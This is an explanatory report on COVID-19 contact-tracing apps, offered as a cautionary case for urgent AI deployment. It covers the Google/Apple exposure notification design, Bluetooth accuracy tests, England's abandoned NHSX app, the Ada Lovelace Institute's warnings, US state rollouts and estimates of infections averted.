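# COVID-19 contact-tracing apps as a cautionary case for deploying AI under urgency

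## How did contact-tracing apps work, and what did they need in order to help?

A contact-tracing app records which other smartphones have been near a user's phone and warns their owners if the user later tests positive for an infection. Governments turned to these apps in the spring of 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when there was no vaccine and lockdowns were the main way to slow the virus. England abandoned its first app after a trial, and American states adopted a shared system from Google and Apple late and unevenly. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) in health care have since cited the episode as a warning about deploying AI in a hurry.

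Most of the apps were not AI. A typical one added up minutes of contact and compared the total with a fixed limit. They are comparable to AI because they were data-driven tools that governments deployed in an emergency, before anyone knew whether they worked.

### Why interviews were too slow

In manual contact tracing, a health worker asks someone who has tested positive whom they have recently been near, then calls those people to advise them to quarantine or get tested. *Exposure Notification* (2021), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the method's limits. People forget whom they met, cannot name the stranger beside them on a bus, and in some cases do not want to talk to an official. Tracing also requires many workers. An association of American local health officials set a benchmark of 30 tracers per 100,000 residents, or about 98,460 nationwide, but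 state health departments reported only 51,855 in December 2020, a month before new cases peaked.

Speed was the harder problem, because much of the spread seemed to take place before symptoms. In *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing*, Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues at the University of Oxford (2020) used public reports to find 40 pairs of patients in which one had very probably infected the other. They estimated that 37% of these infections took place before the first patient had symptoms. A broader model of the early Chinese epidemic gave a higher figure. In that model, each infected person infected 2.0 others on average: 0.9 before symptoms, 0.8 after them, and the rest through contaminated surroundings or from people who never fell ill. Isolating every patient as soon as symptoms began would have removed only the 0.8, leaving an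 average of 1.2, and an epidemic grows as long as that average stays above one. The margins of error were wide (0.2 to 1.1 for the presymptomatic part), but the estimates still suggested that waiting for symptoms would be too slow.

Tracers had to reach contacts before those contacts felt ill, and on average only five days passed between one infection and the next. Ferretti and colleagues concluded that interviews were too slow. They proposed an app that would replace "a week's work of manual contact tracing" with instant signals.

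### One warning, step by step

Google and Apple announced their system, Exposure Notification, on 10 April 2020, and health authorities built their own apps on it. Google's illustrated guide, *COVID-19 Exposure Notification Using Bluetooth Low Energy*, follows two strangers, Alice and Bob, who sit a few feet apart and have a long talk. A few days later, Bob tests positive.

On the day they met, Bob's phone had generated a random number, the daily key, and used it to compute 144 identifiers, one for each ten-minute interval of the day. In Google's *Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* (2020), a standard function turns the daily key into a second key, which the phone uses to encrypt the number of the current interval. Anyone who holds the daily key can regenerate all the identifiers, but someone who has only picked up identifiers cannot recover the key or tell that two of them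 came from the same phone.

Bob's phone broadcast an identifier about four times a second over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, and changed the identifier every 10 to 20 minutes. Alice's phone scanned for identifiers roughly every four minutes and stored any it received.

After Bob's positive test, the health authority gives him a way to prove the result, often a one-time code. If he agrees, his phone uploads its daily keys for up to the past 14 days to a server. The upload contains nothing about Alice. At least once a day, every participating phone in the region downloads the new keys and regenerates the identifiers from them. Each phone then checks its stored list for those identifiers, allowing a time difference of up to two hours either way, and Alice's phone finds a match.

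After a match, the app warns the user only if the contact meets a threshold for time and estimated distance, which the health authority sets, as Google and Apple's *Exposure Notifications Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) explain. Each broadcast includes, in encrypted form, the power at which Bob's phone sent it. Once there is a match, Alice's phone can decrypt that figure and subtract the strength at which the signal arrived. The difference is the attenuation, in decibels (dB), and a low value suggests that the phones were close. The Swiss app counted each minute below 50 dB in full and each minute between 50 and 55 dB as half, and it alerted the user when the total passed 15. For example, ten minutes at 45 dB and eight at 52 dB would total 14, which is too low for an alert. If Alice's total passes the limit, her phone shows a message that doesn't name Bob but says she was recently exposed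 and advises her on what to do next.

A rule like this uses no AI. Ferretti and colleagues mention a Chinese app that showed people a green, amber or red code, reportedly assigned by an AI algorithm that analysed a central database. But *Effective Configurations of a Digital Contact Tracing App* (Hinch, Probert and colleagues, 2020), a report to the digital unit of England's health service (NHSX), mentions machine learning only as a later refinement, once an app had gathered some weeks of data.

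### Who does the matching

The Google/Apple system was decentralised because Alice's phone did the matching itself. In a centralised design, the contact records go to a server that the authorities run, and the server determines whom to warn. NHSX first chose a centralised design. As the Institute of Economic Affairs described it in *The NHSX contact tracing app*, a user who felt ill would answer a questionnaire and, if the answers pointed to infection, could upload a list of recent contacts. The health service's system would then work out which contacts had been close enough for long enough, and alert them.

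Centralised systems give officials more information. *Another Look at Privacy-Preserving Automated Contact Tracing* (2020) points out that in some of these systems officials can identify the people at risk and give them instructions. A server that holds the contacts can also rank them. Hinch and colleagues wanted to score each contact by duration, signal strength and the stage of the patient's illness, and to correct the scoring as test results came in. The Google/Apple system gives an authority much less: the keys of people who report a positive test and, when a user gets an alert, the day, length and signal strength of the contact. The California Department of Public Health told residents that its app was not a contact-tracing app, because in contact tracing a tracer identifies people and gets in touch with them. Bambauer and Ray argued in *COVID-19 Apps Are Terrible* that putting privacy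 above everything was a poor trade, because it produced a tool that rarely gave its users any information.

The centralised design gives the server a record of who meets whom, which *Contact Tracing* (2020), an overview of the technologies and their risks, rates as probably the most serious privacy risk of the approach. The server learns every contact of each infected user, including contacts with healthy people, and these fragments can soon cover a large part of the social network. Someone with other data, such as from social media, could then identify the people in it. Ian Levy, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, accepted that such a risk existed in theory. According to Digital Health's *Privacy risks of contact-tracing app exist 'in theory', cyber expert says* (2020), he added that it would take changes to the app and a lot of other data, which the health service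 did not allow. That reassurance depends on rules that can change, however. Singapore's authorities later announced that police could use contact-tracing data in criminal investigations, as *Hansel and Gretel and the Virus* (2021) notes.

Decentralised designs carry a different privacy risk because they publish the codes of infected users. Someone who met few people on a given day may be able to work out who was ill. *TraceSecure* (2020) treats this risk as unacceptable and proposes letting the government see a pseudonymised contact network instead. *Hansel and Gretel and the Virus* also argues that the Google/Apple system leaves a dormant capacity for mass surveillance in the phone's operating system. The choice of design also had practical effects, because Apple restricted what apps outside that system could do in the background, which hurt the NHSX app on iPhones.

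### Signal strength is a poor ruler

Both designs use signal strength to estimate distance. A radio signal weakens as it travels, but it also weakens when it passes through a body, varies with how a person holds the phone, and bounces off metal.

Leith and Farrell (2020), in *Measurement-based evaluation of Google/Apple Exposure Notification API for proximity detection*, tested how much this matters on a Dublin commuter tram. They gave seven volunteers the same model of Google phone and had them sit in set positions for three 15-minute sessions. The volunteers swapped seats between sessions, and in the last session, two of them put their phones in their trouser pockets. This gave readings for 108 pairs of phone positions, about half of them less than 2 metres apart.

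Attenuation showed little relation to distance. When different people sat in the same seats, the readings often rose or fell by 10 dB, while the Swiss rule depended on a band only 5 dB wide. Leith and Farrell then applied the rules of three national apps to their data.

| App | Condition for an alert | Alerts among pairs within 2 m | Alerts among pairs beyond 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss | Minutes below 50 dB, plus half the minutes at 50–55 dB, exceed 15 | 0% | 0% |
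| German | Minutes below 55 dB, plus half the minutes at 55–63 dB, exceed 10 | 9% | 9% |
| Italian | Minutes below 73 dB exceed 15 | about 50% | about 50% |

(The paper's abstract gives zero for the German rule, but the detailed results show zero at a 15-minute limit and 9% at the 10-minute limit that the app used.) A useful rule would alert most of the near pairs and few of the distant ones. Equal rates mean that the app did no better than picking passengers at random. The loose Italian threshold caught more of the real contacts, but it also produced correspondingly more false alarms.

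The tram test involved only one tram, one Android model and seven people, but a companion test on a Dublin bus had a similar result. Leith and Farrell (2021), in *Measurement-based evaluation of Google/Apple Exposure Notification API for proximity detection*, found that the Swiss rule triggered no alerts on the bus, though every pair of phones was within 2 metres for at least 15 minutes. Bluetooth may work better in everyday settings than inside a metal vehicle. Elmokashfi, Sundnes and colleagues (2021), in *Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic control through digital contact tracing*, used contact records from 12.5% of Norwegian adults and measured the "technological tracing efficacy" of the country's first app at 80%. But that was a different app, and the figure is an average over many settings, so it does not show that detection works on trams. Public transport is also where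 an app should be most useful, because passengers cannot name each other to a tracer.

### From uptake to contacts covered

A contact-tracing app can record a contact only if both people have it, even if its sensor is perfect. If a share p of the population uses the app and people mix at random, the chance that both people in a contact have it is p². The app therefore covers 36% of contacts at 60% uptake, about 8% at 28% uptake, and only 1% at 10% uptake.

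The app also has to register the contact, the infected user has to get tested and report the result, and the person alerted has to act on it. If d is the share of contacts detected, r the share of infected users who report, and a the share of alerted people who act, the app interrupts roughly p² × d × r × a of risky contacts. Suppose that d is 0.8, as Hinch and colleagues assumed, and, for illustration, that half of infected users report and half of the people warned stay at home. At 60% uptake, the 36% then falls to about 7%, and at 28% uptake the result is 1.6%. Doubling uptake quadruples the benefit, while doubling the share who report only doubles it. Delay reduces the benefit further, because a warning can't prevent infections the contact has already passed on. GAO found that some American states struggled to promptly send the codes users needed to report a positive test.

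People do not mix at random, so an app can cover more contacts than p² predicts if its users mostly meet each other. In a country with 28% uptake, for example, all the users might belong to one half of the population that never meets the other half. Uptake in that half would be 56%, so the app would cover 31% of contacts there and none in the other half, or about 16% overall, twice what p² predicts. Knowledge at Wharton similarly argued that the apps suited fairly tight communities such as universities, where many people might join.

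Clustering can also make an app less effective. WeHealth's *How many people need to use exposure notification for it to work?* describes a worry at the University of Arizona, which used the company's app, that careful students might install it while those going to parties might not. An app used mainly by people who rarely catch the virus will cover few infections, even if it covers many contacts.

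### The Oxford models and the 60% figure

Hinch and colleagues, from the same Oxford group as Ferretti, included these factors in a simulation of a city of one million people, who lived in households, went to work or school and met strangers. After a 35-day lockdown, everyone under 70 went back to normal mixing. The app then suppressed the epidemic if 80% of smartphone owners, or 56% of the whole population, used it.

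The simulation made generous assumptions. The app registered 80% of contacts, and everyone warned went into isolation, with 2% dropping out each day. Warnings also went out as soon as a user reported symptoms. When alerts had to wait for a positive test, even one that took only 24 hours, the simulation produced more cases and deaths than when alerts went out at once and a negative test released people from quarantine. Many countries in continental Europe were planning to wait for the test, so the 56% figure was not a forecast for their apps. Immediate alerts could also put many people in quarantine. Under the most cautious setting, which also quarantined the households of contacts, the app only halved the number of people in quarantine compared with a lockdown.

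At lower uptake, deaths in the simulation fell roughly in proportion to the number of users, even though p² is close to zero when few people use the app. Christophe Fraser, who led the group, had also expected almost no benefit at low uptake, but told MIT Technology Review that the simulations showed more than the team had thought (reproduced in jmason.ie's *Links for 2020-06-06*, 2020). The apps helped even at low uptake because small reductions in transmission compound. If an app lowers the number of people each case infects by 2%, then after 20 rounds of infection, or about 100 days, new cases are a third lower than without the app (0.98 to the power 20 is about 0.67), provided that there are still plenty of people left to infect.

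*Digital contact tracing can slow or even stop coronavirus transmission* (University of Oxford, 2020), the press release for the study, said in one sentence that uptake of approximately 60% could stop the epidemic and that lower uptake would still reduce cases and deaths. Only the first point became widely known. *Coronavirus apps' fatal flaw* (Kahn, 2020), published in Fortune on 26 May, said in its headline that almost everyone had to use the apps "or they won't work". Linux Foundation Public Health (2020) quotes a spokeswoman for the Oxford team who called the idea of a 60% minimum misreporting. It also cites a later model by the team, based on Washington State data, in which 15% uptake cut infections by about 8% and deaths by about 6%.

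The correction was right about the model, but the encouraging numbers for low uptake also came from simulations. The press release's estimate that the app would avert one infection for every one or two users depended on people following the app's instructions to isolate. Hinch and colleagues described the accuracy of Bluetooth as a measure of transmission risk as "currently uncertain", and proposed to resolve this uncertainty by testing people in quarantine after the app was in use.

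## Why was the first NHSX app abandoned, and what had the Ada Lovelace Institute warned?

The Oxford team proposed to wait until people were using the app to find out how well Bluetooth measured risk. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society, wanted evidence first, and in April 2020 it told the government that nothing yet justified releasing such an app nationwide. NHSX began a trial in May and abandoned its app in June, mainly because of a fault on iPhones.

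### The review of 20 April 2020

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exit through the App Store?* (2020) is a rapid evidence review, based on existing research and expert opinion rather than new experiments. More than twenty people advised on it, from fields including public health, law and behavioural science. The Institute's *Should the UK Government use technology to transition …?* (2020) lists among the experts Susan Michie, who directed a centre for behaviour change at University College London, and Jeni Tennison, who ran the Open Data Institute. Some of the group met online on 7 April. The experts did not directly endorse the conclusions, and the Institute expected any final verdict to be out of date within days.

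The review covered contact-tracing apps, symptom trackers (in which people report how they feel) and digital immunity certificates, which would show that someone had recovered and was presumably immune. The Institute found "an absence of evidence to support the immediate national deployment" of any of the three. It also judged that the technical limits and social risks of contact-tracing apps outweighed their value. It still thought the government was right to explore such tools, and that an app might later help human tracers.

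Some of its reasons were technical. Two phones can be close together without their owners being at much risk, and an app can't detect the ventilation or wind that affects that risk. Users could also send false reports of infection. An app that relied on confirmed cases would need widespread testing, and the UK had carried out fewer than 300,000 tests. No public study had yet measured whether any country's contact-tracing app worked.

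The social reasons were about who would use the app and what they would do after a warning. About 22% of British adults had no smartphone, rising to 45% of those over 55, who were more vulnerable to the virus. People with reason to fear the police or immigration officials might avoid the app. People told to isolate might need financial support, and might follow an app's instructions less readily than a human tracer's. A poor app could also make its users feel safer than they were.

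These points support the review's wider objection to "tech-solutionism", in which a government starts from a technology and fits its policy around it. The term, short for technological solutionism, means treating a social or institutional problem as one that a technical product can solve by itself. A warning on a phone does not stop an infection unless someone provides a test, supports the person who stays at home and traces the contacts who have no phone. The government had not yet published a strategy explaining how the app would fit with those services. The Institute quoted Jason Bay, who led the work on Singapore's app and thought contact tracing should remain "a human-fronted process". It also quoted two epidemiologists who thought apps could make up for the weaknesses of interviews.

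The Institute proposed a Group of Advisors on Technology in Emergencies (GATE), which would sit beside SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group, and have the authority to hold an app back until it decided the app was ready. GATE would consider whether human tracers needed the app, whether tests were widely available and whether more than 60% of the population might use it. The Institute also asked Parliament to pass a new Act that would limit who could use the data and for what, require the data's deletion, and bar uses such as immigration cases and dismissals by employers. Installing the app would stay voluntary.

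The 60% condition is the weakest part of the proposal. The Institute acknowledged the Oxford team's view that lower uptake could still help, yet it made 60% uptake part of the test for release. Applying that test strictly might therefore have blocked a useful app.

In early May the Institute followed the review with a paper on the milestones an app should meet before a national rollout. According to *Ada Lovelace Institute warns on possible loss of public trust* (2020), a notice from the technology law society SCL, the milestones included technical and practical limits for developers to overcome, and policy and scrutiny measures for the government to put in place. The Institute argued that people would not adopt an ineffective or untrustworthy app, and that such an app could harm their health and their trust. SCL published the notice on 5 May, the day after the NHSX app went live on the Isle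 of Wight.

### Why NHSX started early and wanted central data

NHSX had begun the project two months earlier. Its chief executive, Matthew Gould, later told the public inquiry into the pandemic that he had chaired a workshop on 7 March at which the Oxford researchers presented their idea (Gould, 2025, *Witness Statement of Matthew Gould*). On 20 March the health secretary, Matt Hancock, received a paper that gave the app four aims: to reduce the number of people each case infected, to control the flow of patients into hospitals, to help people return to normal life and to gather data for health planners.

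In Digital Health's *Gould says NHSX "took a punt and started quickly"* (2020), Gould admits that starting quickly was a gamble. It was a reasonable one, because vaccines were a long way off, lockdown was also doing harm, and software was cheap by comparison. Waiting could not have produced all the evidence the Institute wanted, since some of it could come only from people using an app.

NHSX already had a centralised design when Google and Apple announced their system on 10 April. It compared the two and kept its own. A written answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*, gives the reasons. A central record of which phones had been close together would let the health service change its rules for alerts, give more accurate advice and spot false alarms. False alarms mattered because the app acted on symptoms that users reported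 themselves, before any test. Gould adds that anonymised data from the app would have been of "enormous value" in tracking the virus and judging the effect of policies.

Officials still held this view in the week before the switch, when the health department said that a system like Google and Apple's would not let it assess people's relative risk or react quickly to new scientific advice, according to IT Pro's *UK gov abandons contact-tracing app in favour of Apple-Google API*.

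The government had a stronger case for starting early than for the promises it made. IT Pro's *UK's contact-tracing app will be ready in "two to three weeks"* reported Gould's estimate, which he gave days after the decision to use a centralised design. According to Digital Health's *Results of first week of test and trace are in* (2020), officials expected a national rollout in mid-May, and the prime minister then promised a "world beating" test and trace system by June. The human tracing service opened on 28 May without the app, which the department still expected in "the coming weeks". Gould himself advises leaders in a future pandemic to avoid unrealistic timescales for new technology.

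### The Isle of Wight trial

NHSX chose the Isle of Wight because it is an island with a single health service trust. Health and council workers got the app on 5 May and all residents on 7 May. The official evaluation, NHS Test and Trace's *NHS COVID-19 app* (2021), reports 56,231 downloads, equal to about 40% of the population. More than 40,000 came in the first two days. The true share may be a little lower because some people may have installed the app on several devices. Most users found the app easy to use, but more than 70% wrongly believed that it collected their location.

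The trial could not show whether the app prevented infections, because the island had few cases and the evaluators did not try to measure the effect. When a user reported symptoms, the app reminded that person's contacts to wash their hands, keep their distance and report any symptoms of their own. It did not ask them to isolate, which the Oxford model depended on.

Infections on the Isle of Wight did fall. *Lessons from the Isle of Wight's success in controlling its COVID-19 epidemic*, by the Oxford researcher Michelle Kendall, compared the island's epidemic with those of similar areas. The inquiry also asked Gould about a finding that the average number of people each case infected on the island had dropped sharply, to below the English average, as soon as the programme began. Gould accepts that the drop was significant, but says nobody can tell whether the app, the islanders' involvement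 in a trial, or something else caused it. Testing and human tracing had arrived on the island at about the same time as the app.

Gould also says that the pilot was meant to show how people used the app, not to test the technology, because tests in controlled conditions had already shown that it worked. Results from later field trials make that confidence hard to understand.

### The fault on iPhones

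A contact-tracing app has to work while the phone is in a pocket, but Apple lifted its limits on background Bluetooth only for apps built on the Google/Apple system. The health minister, Lord Bethell, explained in a letter to a parliamentary committee that iPhones therefore had difficulty registering other users. Bethell (2020) adds that Singapore found the same problem only after releasing its app to the whole population.

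NHSX measured the problem in field trials that compared a second version of its centralised app with a prototype on the Google/Apple system. Gould and Bailie (2020) reported the results to Hancock on 15 June in *NHS COVID 19 App*.

| | NHSX's centralised app, version 2 | Prototype on the Google/Apple system |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts detected on Android phones | 69% | 99% |
| Contacts detected on iPhones | 4% | 99% |
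| Distance | Average error of 0.5 m with a new algorithm, on simulated data | No estimate, only a score based on signal strength |
| Duration | Varied widely and often came out too short | More consistent, but often 15 minutes for contacts of 12 to 13 |
| Expected national release | Early July | Mid-August |

(The press gave a slightly higher figure for Android phones: 75% in PoliticsHome's *NHS coronavirus app to be scrapped after only detecting 4% of contacts*.)

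The iPhones sent out their own identifiers but failed to receive those of other phones, so an infected iPhone owner would have uploaded an almost empty contact list. At the island's 40% uptake, about 40% of that owner's contacts would also have had the app if people mixed at random. An iPhone that registered 4% of those would have recorded about 1.6% of all its owner's contacts.

Gould and Bailie told Hancock that neither version was precise enough for national release. They expected the Google/Apple system to take six weeks longer, but recommended it because they thought its distance problem would be easier to solve than the fault on iPhones. By then ministers were already lowering expectations. ITV News' *Timeline* (2020) records that Hancock played down the app on 16 June and that Bethell told MPs the next day that it might not be ready until winter.

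The government announced the switch on 18 June. Its notice, *Next phase of NHS coronavirus (COVID-19) app announced*, describes the decision as combining the two apps. This overstated NHSX's role, since the centralised design had been abandoned and NHSX could mainly contribute its work on measuring distance. Hancock (2020), in *Health and Social Care Secretary's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)*, blamed Apple, saying "our app won't work, because Apple won't change their system". He also said the NHSX app could measure distance, but the accuracy figure that Gould and Bailie had given him came from simulated data.

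Hancock also said that work on both apps began as soon as Google and Apple started on their system. Gould and Bailie date the start of work on the second app to 6 May, almost four weeks after the companies' announcement. Apple did not give NHSX access to its system until 9 May, so starting earlier might not have helped much. Still, NHSX had known since 10 April that the companies would require a decentralised design.

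### The cost and the replacement

Bethell put the cost of the app at £10.8 million in June. About £4 million of that went on work specific to the abandoned version, according to Digital Health's *Total cost of NHS contact-tracing app set to top £35 million* (2020). The National Audit Office (2024) gives a total of £35 million for the app in 2020–21, but warns that the figure comes from unaudited data. The greater loss was time, because the replacement arrived four months later than officials had first expected.

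Simon Thompson, a former Apple manager, ran the new project. In *Witness Statement of Simon Thompson*, Thompson (2025) describes how his team tried to give people reasons to install the app besides contact tracing. It showed the risk level in the user's area, helped users book a test, counted down their days of isolation and let them check in at pubs and other venues by scanning a code. The team tested the app in Newham, a diverse London borough, and on the Isle of Wight. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute improved its estimates of distance.

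In August, members of the original team told the deputy chief medical officer that they had solved the centralised app's technical problems. Thompson passed the message on and continued with the replacement.

The government launched the replacement app in England and Wales on 24 September 2020. The Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS COVID-19 app launches across England and Wales* (2020) describes it as a tool to use alongside national and local contact tracing, the role the Institute had recommended. By 13 October, people had downloaded it 17.5 million times, equivalent to about 36% of adults. Researchers later estimated that it had prevented many infections.

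### How the warnings compare with events

The Institute was right that phones would measure contact imprecisely. In June neither the centralised app nor the Google/Apple prototype met NHSX's minimum requirements, and the prototype's main weakness was estimating distance. But the centralised app failed at a more basic level because iPhones missed nearly all contacts, near or far.

The Ada Lovelace Institute came close to predicting this. In describing Singapore's app, it noted that iPhone users had to keep their phones unlocked with the app open on the screen. It added that Apple would remove this restriction in early May, but only for apps that matched identifiers on the phone. Anyone who knew that NHSX wanted a central server could have inferred that the restriction would still apply to its app. The Institute, which did not yet know which design NHSX would use, did not draw that conclusion,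 and it left the problem out of both its list of technical limitations and its conditions for release.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's warning about trust proved only partly right. The Department of Health and Social Care's evaluation reported that 24% of the smartphone owners in the island survey who had not downloaded the app gave privacy as the reason, making it the most common specific reason. Thompson's team found in Newham that distrust of the government put people off. But distrust was not the reason the first app was abandoned. Uptake on the island was higher than officials had expected, and Gould says that privacy was secondary to technical performance in the choice between the two designs.

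The evidence gave more support to the concern about exclusion. Among smartphone owners on the island, 87% of white respondents said they had downloaded the app, compared with 77% of those from other ethnic groups. By age, the figure was 87% for people aged 55 to 69 and 79% for those over 70. These gaps are small, few young people answered the survey, and the figures leave out everyone without a smartphone. The replacement app added another barrier because it did not run on iPhones older than the 6S. Thompson recalls that about a fifth of the smartphones in use were incompatible.

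Uptake was well below 60% in both cases, as the Institute had feared, though an app didn't need 60% uptake to be useful.

The Institute's main warning was that a rushed release would damage public trust. This was not really tested, because the government never released the faulty app nationally. It ran a pilot and field trials, found the fault and stopped. That is much closer to what the Institute had asked for than the word "abandoned" suggests, and it compares well with what Singapore did. The government was hastier in making promises about the app than in deploying it. Breaking those promises may have harmed trust and reduced uptake of the replacement, but millions of people still installed it.

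The Institute had also warned that private companies might end up making public health policy in a crisis. Apple's rules later did much to determine whether the English health service could hold data centrally. Those rules also produced the kind of privacy-protecting design that the Institute favoured, but without the legislation it had called for.

It is hard to say how much the review influenced any of this. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists the review's effects on its website: an MP brought it to a parliamentary committee, the data protection regulator cited it as evidence, and the Institute's staff joined a meeting with NHSX about the future of the app. An unofficial source in government also told the Institute that the review appeared in ministers' briefing notes. Four organisations offered to form GATE, but the list does not record that the government ever set it up. NHSX had an ethics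 advisory board, which met weekly from 2 April to 18 June. One of the board's principles was that there should be good reason to believe the app would be effective. The board could advise and challenge NHSX, but the Institute wanted a body that would have to approve an app before its release. Gould and Bailie base their case for the switch on the field trials and other countries' experience, and do not mention the review.

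## How widely was the Google/Apple system used, and did it prevent infections?

Unlike England and Wales, the United States had no national app. States and territories lead their own pandemic response, so each decided whether to launch one. GAO found that by June 2021, 26 of 56 jurisdictions (the states, the territories and the District of Columbia) had launched an app, all using the Google/Apple system. Virginia was first, in August 2020, and Massachusetts launched its app ten months later. Only about 21 jurisdictions had an app at the start of January 2021, the month new cases peaked. According to *Use of Digital COVID-19 Exposure Notifications at a Large Gathering*, 28 states eventually had a system.

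GAO also asked seven states without an app, including Texas and Oregon, why they didn't have one. Officials cited poor phone coverage in rural areas and feared that an app would draw staff and money away from responding to natural disasters and distributing vaccines.

### Buying an app for the first time

GAO knew of no app of this kind in public use before the pandemic, so health departments had no earlier purchase to learn from. It interviewed officials in nine states that had launched one, all of which had limited technical expertise and needed outside help. Development, including legal review of contracts, marketing preparation and sometimes a pilot, took from under two months to more than five. Officials in three states compared the experience to "building the plane while flying it".

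In September 2020 Google and Apple offered a simpler option called Express. A state sent the companies a file with its alert thresholds and the wording of its messages. Google produced an Android app from the file, and iPhone owners only had to turn on a setting. The Association of Public Health Laboratories also ran servers that states could share, so a Virginia commuter's phone could recognise one from Maryland.

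The apps were fairly cheap to develop. One state paid nothing because a non-profit built its app, and the highest development cost reported to GAO was $700,000. States spent more on marketing the apps, between $380,000 and $3.2 million. Downloads ranged from 280,000 in Alabama to 2.5 million in Colorado.

| State | Version | Downloads or activations by June 2021 | Uptake reported by the state | Population counted |
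|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | Custom app and Express | 1.20 million | 49% | Smartphone owners |
| Colorado | Express | 2.51 million | 42% | Not given |
| Washington | Express | 2.07 million | 34% | Adults |
| Virginia | Custom app and Express | 1.10 million | 26% | Smartphone owners aged 18 to 65 |
| Minnesota | Custom app and Express | 1.42 million | 25% | All residents |
| North Carolina | Custom app | 0.85 million | 9% | Adults |
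| Pennsylvania | Custom app | 0.91 million | 8% | Smartphone owners |

These percentages are hard to compare because states used different populations as the denominator. Nevada's 49% falls to 39% as a share of all residents. Google and Apple told GAO that uptake quadrupled in four states that added Express to a custom app. Easier installation probably attracted users, but part of the increase may come from how states counted them. States could count downloads of a custom app, but had to estimate Express activations on iPhones from how often people opened the app's logo image.

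Downloads also overstate use. By early January 2021, people had downloaded Pennsylvania's app 638,797 times, but the app was active on only about 357,000 phones, equal to 3.2% of the population (Jeon, Rainisch and colleagues, 2023, *Estimated Cases Averted by COVID-19 Digital Exposure Notification, Pennsylvania, USA*).

### Waiting for a code

In several states, infected users had to wait for a contact tracer to read out their code over the phone, so the app depended on the overstretched service it was supposed to relieve. GAO found that the call could take several days to come when cases surged, and that some tracers forgot to ask whether the person had the app. Five of the nine states later automated the process, for instance by sending codes in text messages. One of them went from issuing 15 codes a day to 85, but in another state people still waited four days on average after a positive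 test.

Jeon and colleagues, from Pennsylvania's health department and the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), studied the app's use in the state, excluding Philadelphia, for eight weeks from 8 November 2020. Tracers interviewed only a fifth of the people who tested positive. Among those 77,477 people they identified 786 app users, of whom 390 entered a code to report their result. If app users had caught the virus as often as everyone else, about 12,000 of them would have tested positive in that time. The 390 reports set off 233 alerts. On the study's measure, an alert took six days to arrive, as long as a tracer's call, so the app had lost its main advantage, which was speed.

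Jeon and colleagues used a CDC simulation of the epidemic to estimate that the alerts prevented 2 cases if 10% of the people alerted complied with quarantine, and 16 if 50% did. They estimated by the same method that manual tracing prevented between 10,168 and 17,151 cases. If half the population had actively used the app and nothing else had changed, the alerts could have prevented up to 3,995 cases.

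### GAO's five challenges and four options

GAO identified five challenges with the apps: delays in getting verification codes, inaccurate distance measurements, privacy and security concerns, low adoption, and a lack of evidence that the apps worked.

Part of the privacy problem was that none of the nine states published the independent privacy and security assessments the CDC had recommended. Five had assessments carried out but did not publish them, and the other four had none. No federal law clearly protected the data either. Officials in six of the 11 states that gave GAO information on uptake named fear of government surveillance as a leading obstacle, although the apps did not collect anyone's location. Awareness was also low, and one state tried and failed to recruit churches and a college football programme to promote its app.

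GAO set out four options for policymakers, without recommending any of them:

- fund research into better measurement, though the results might not suit the next pandemic;
- promote uniform standards for privacy and security;
- develop best practices for promoting apps, issuing codes and measuring results;
- strengthen the national strategy, which could include a national app for states to adopt if they wished.

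The last two are closest to the problems that states had. A more accurate distance sensor would have helped little in Pennsylvania, where hardly any infected users entered a code.

### England and Wales: two methods, two answers

The replacement NHS app had far more users. Chris Wymant, Luca Ferretti and colleagues, from the Oxford group that had proposed the original app, published an evaluation in *Nature* in 2021. They used two methods to estimate how many cases the app averted between its launch and the end of 2020.

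The first was a model that multiplied the number of alerts by the share of alerted users who were infected, the fraction of their infectious period that remained, the reduction in their risky contacts, and the number of further infections that each prevented infection would have led to. About 6% of alerted users later tested positive. Nobody had measured how far people cut their contacts, so the researchers assumed an average reduction of 60%, with a plausible range from 38% to 82%.

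The second method compared cases in similar neighbouring local authorities with different levels of app uptake. It does not need to assume how many people followed the alerts, because the local case numbers already reflect whatever people did after receiving one. It does assume that nothing else linked to uptake explains the difference in cases. That assumption is hard to satisfy, because in places where many people install a health app, more people may also work from home or keep their distance from others.

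SPS's *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App*, a summary from an NHS pharmacy service, gives estimates of 284,000 cases averted from the model and 594,000 (range 317,000–914,000) from the comparison of areas. Each additional percentage point of uptake reduced cases by 0.8% in the model and 2.3% in the comparison. Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, put the overall reductions at 13% (range 5–19%) and 24% (14–33%) of all cases. They think the second estimate may be higher partly because of remaining differences between areas. The app may also have helped in ways the model left out, for example by making it easier to book a test or by making users more careful in the hope of avoiding an alert.

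An accidental experiment supports the view that the app itself had an effect. On 29 October 2020 a new version changed the settings, and each infected user who reported a test then set off 2.9 times as many alerts. The estimated effect rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. Some rise in the model's estimate was automatic, because the model multiplies by the number of alerts. The rise in the estimate from comparing areas is stronger evidence, because long-standing differences between neighbouring towns would not suddenly have mattered more when the app's settings changed.

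### The first full year

Kendall and colleagues extended the model to the app's first year and estimated that it prevented about 1 million cases (range 450,000 to 1.4 million), 44,000 hospital cases and 9,600 deaths (range 4,600 to 13,000). They kept the assumption of a 60% cut in risky contacts until 17 May 2021, then lowered it to 40% (range 20–60%), because public opinion had changed and the government later stopped telling vaccinated contacts to isolate. They could not repeat the comparison of areas because people travelled more once restrictions eased, and immunity from vaccines and earlier infections varied from place to place.

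The app sent about 7 million alerts that year, or seven for each case averted. Uptake settled at 23% of the population in December 2020 and rose again in spring 2021, when pubs and other venues had to record their visitors and the app offered an easy way to check in. The press called the large number of alerts that summer a "pingdemic". The number of phones with contact tracing switched on fell from 13.9 million in late June to 10.6 million in September. Only about half (40–55%) of the users who recorded a positive test agreed to let the app warn their contacts.

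The data also show that, at every point in the year, recently alerted users had higher odds of reporting a positive test than other users, by a factor that ranged from 2.4 to 77. This is compatible with the Dublin tram test, in which alerts were no better than chance at picking out the passengers within 2 metres. Anyone who has shared a tram with an infected person is at greater risk than the average app user, so alerts could find people at higher risk even if Bluetooth measured distance badly.

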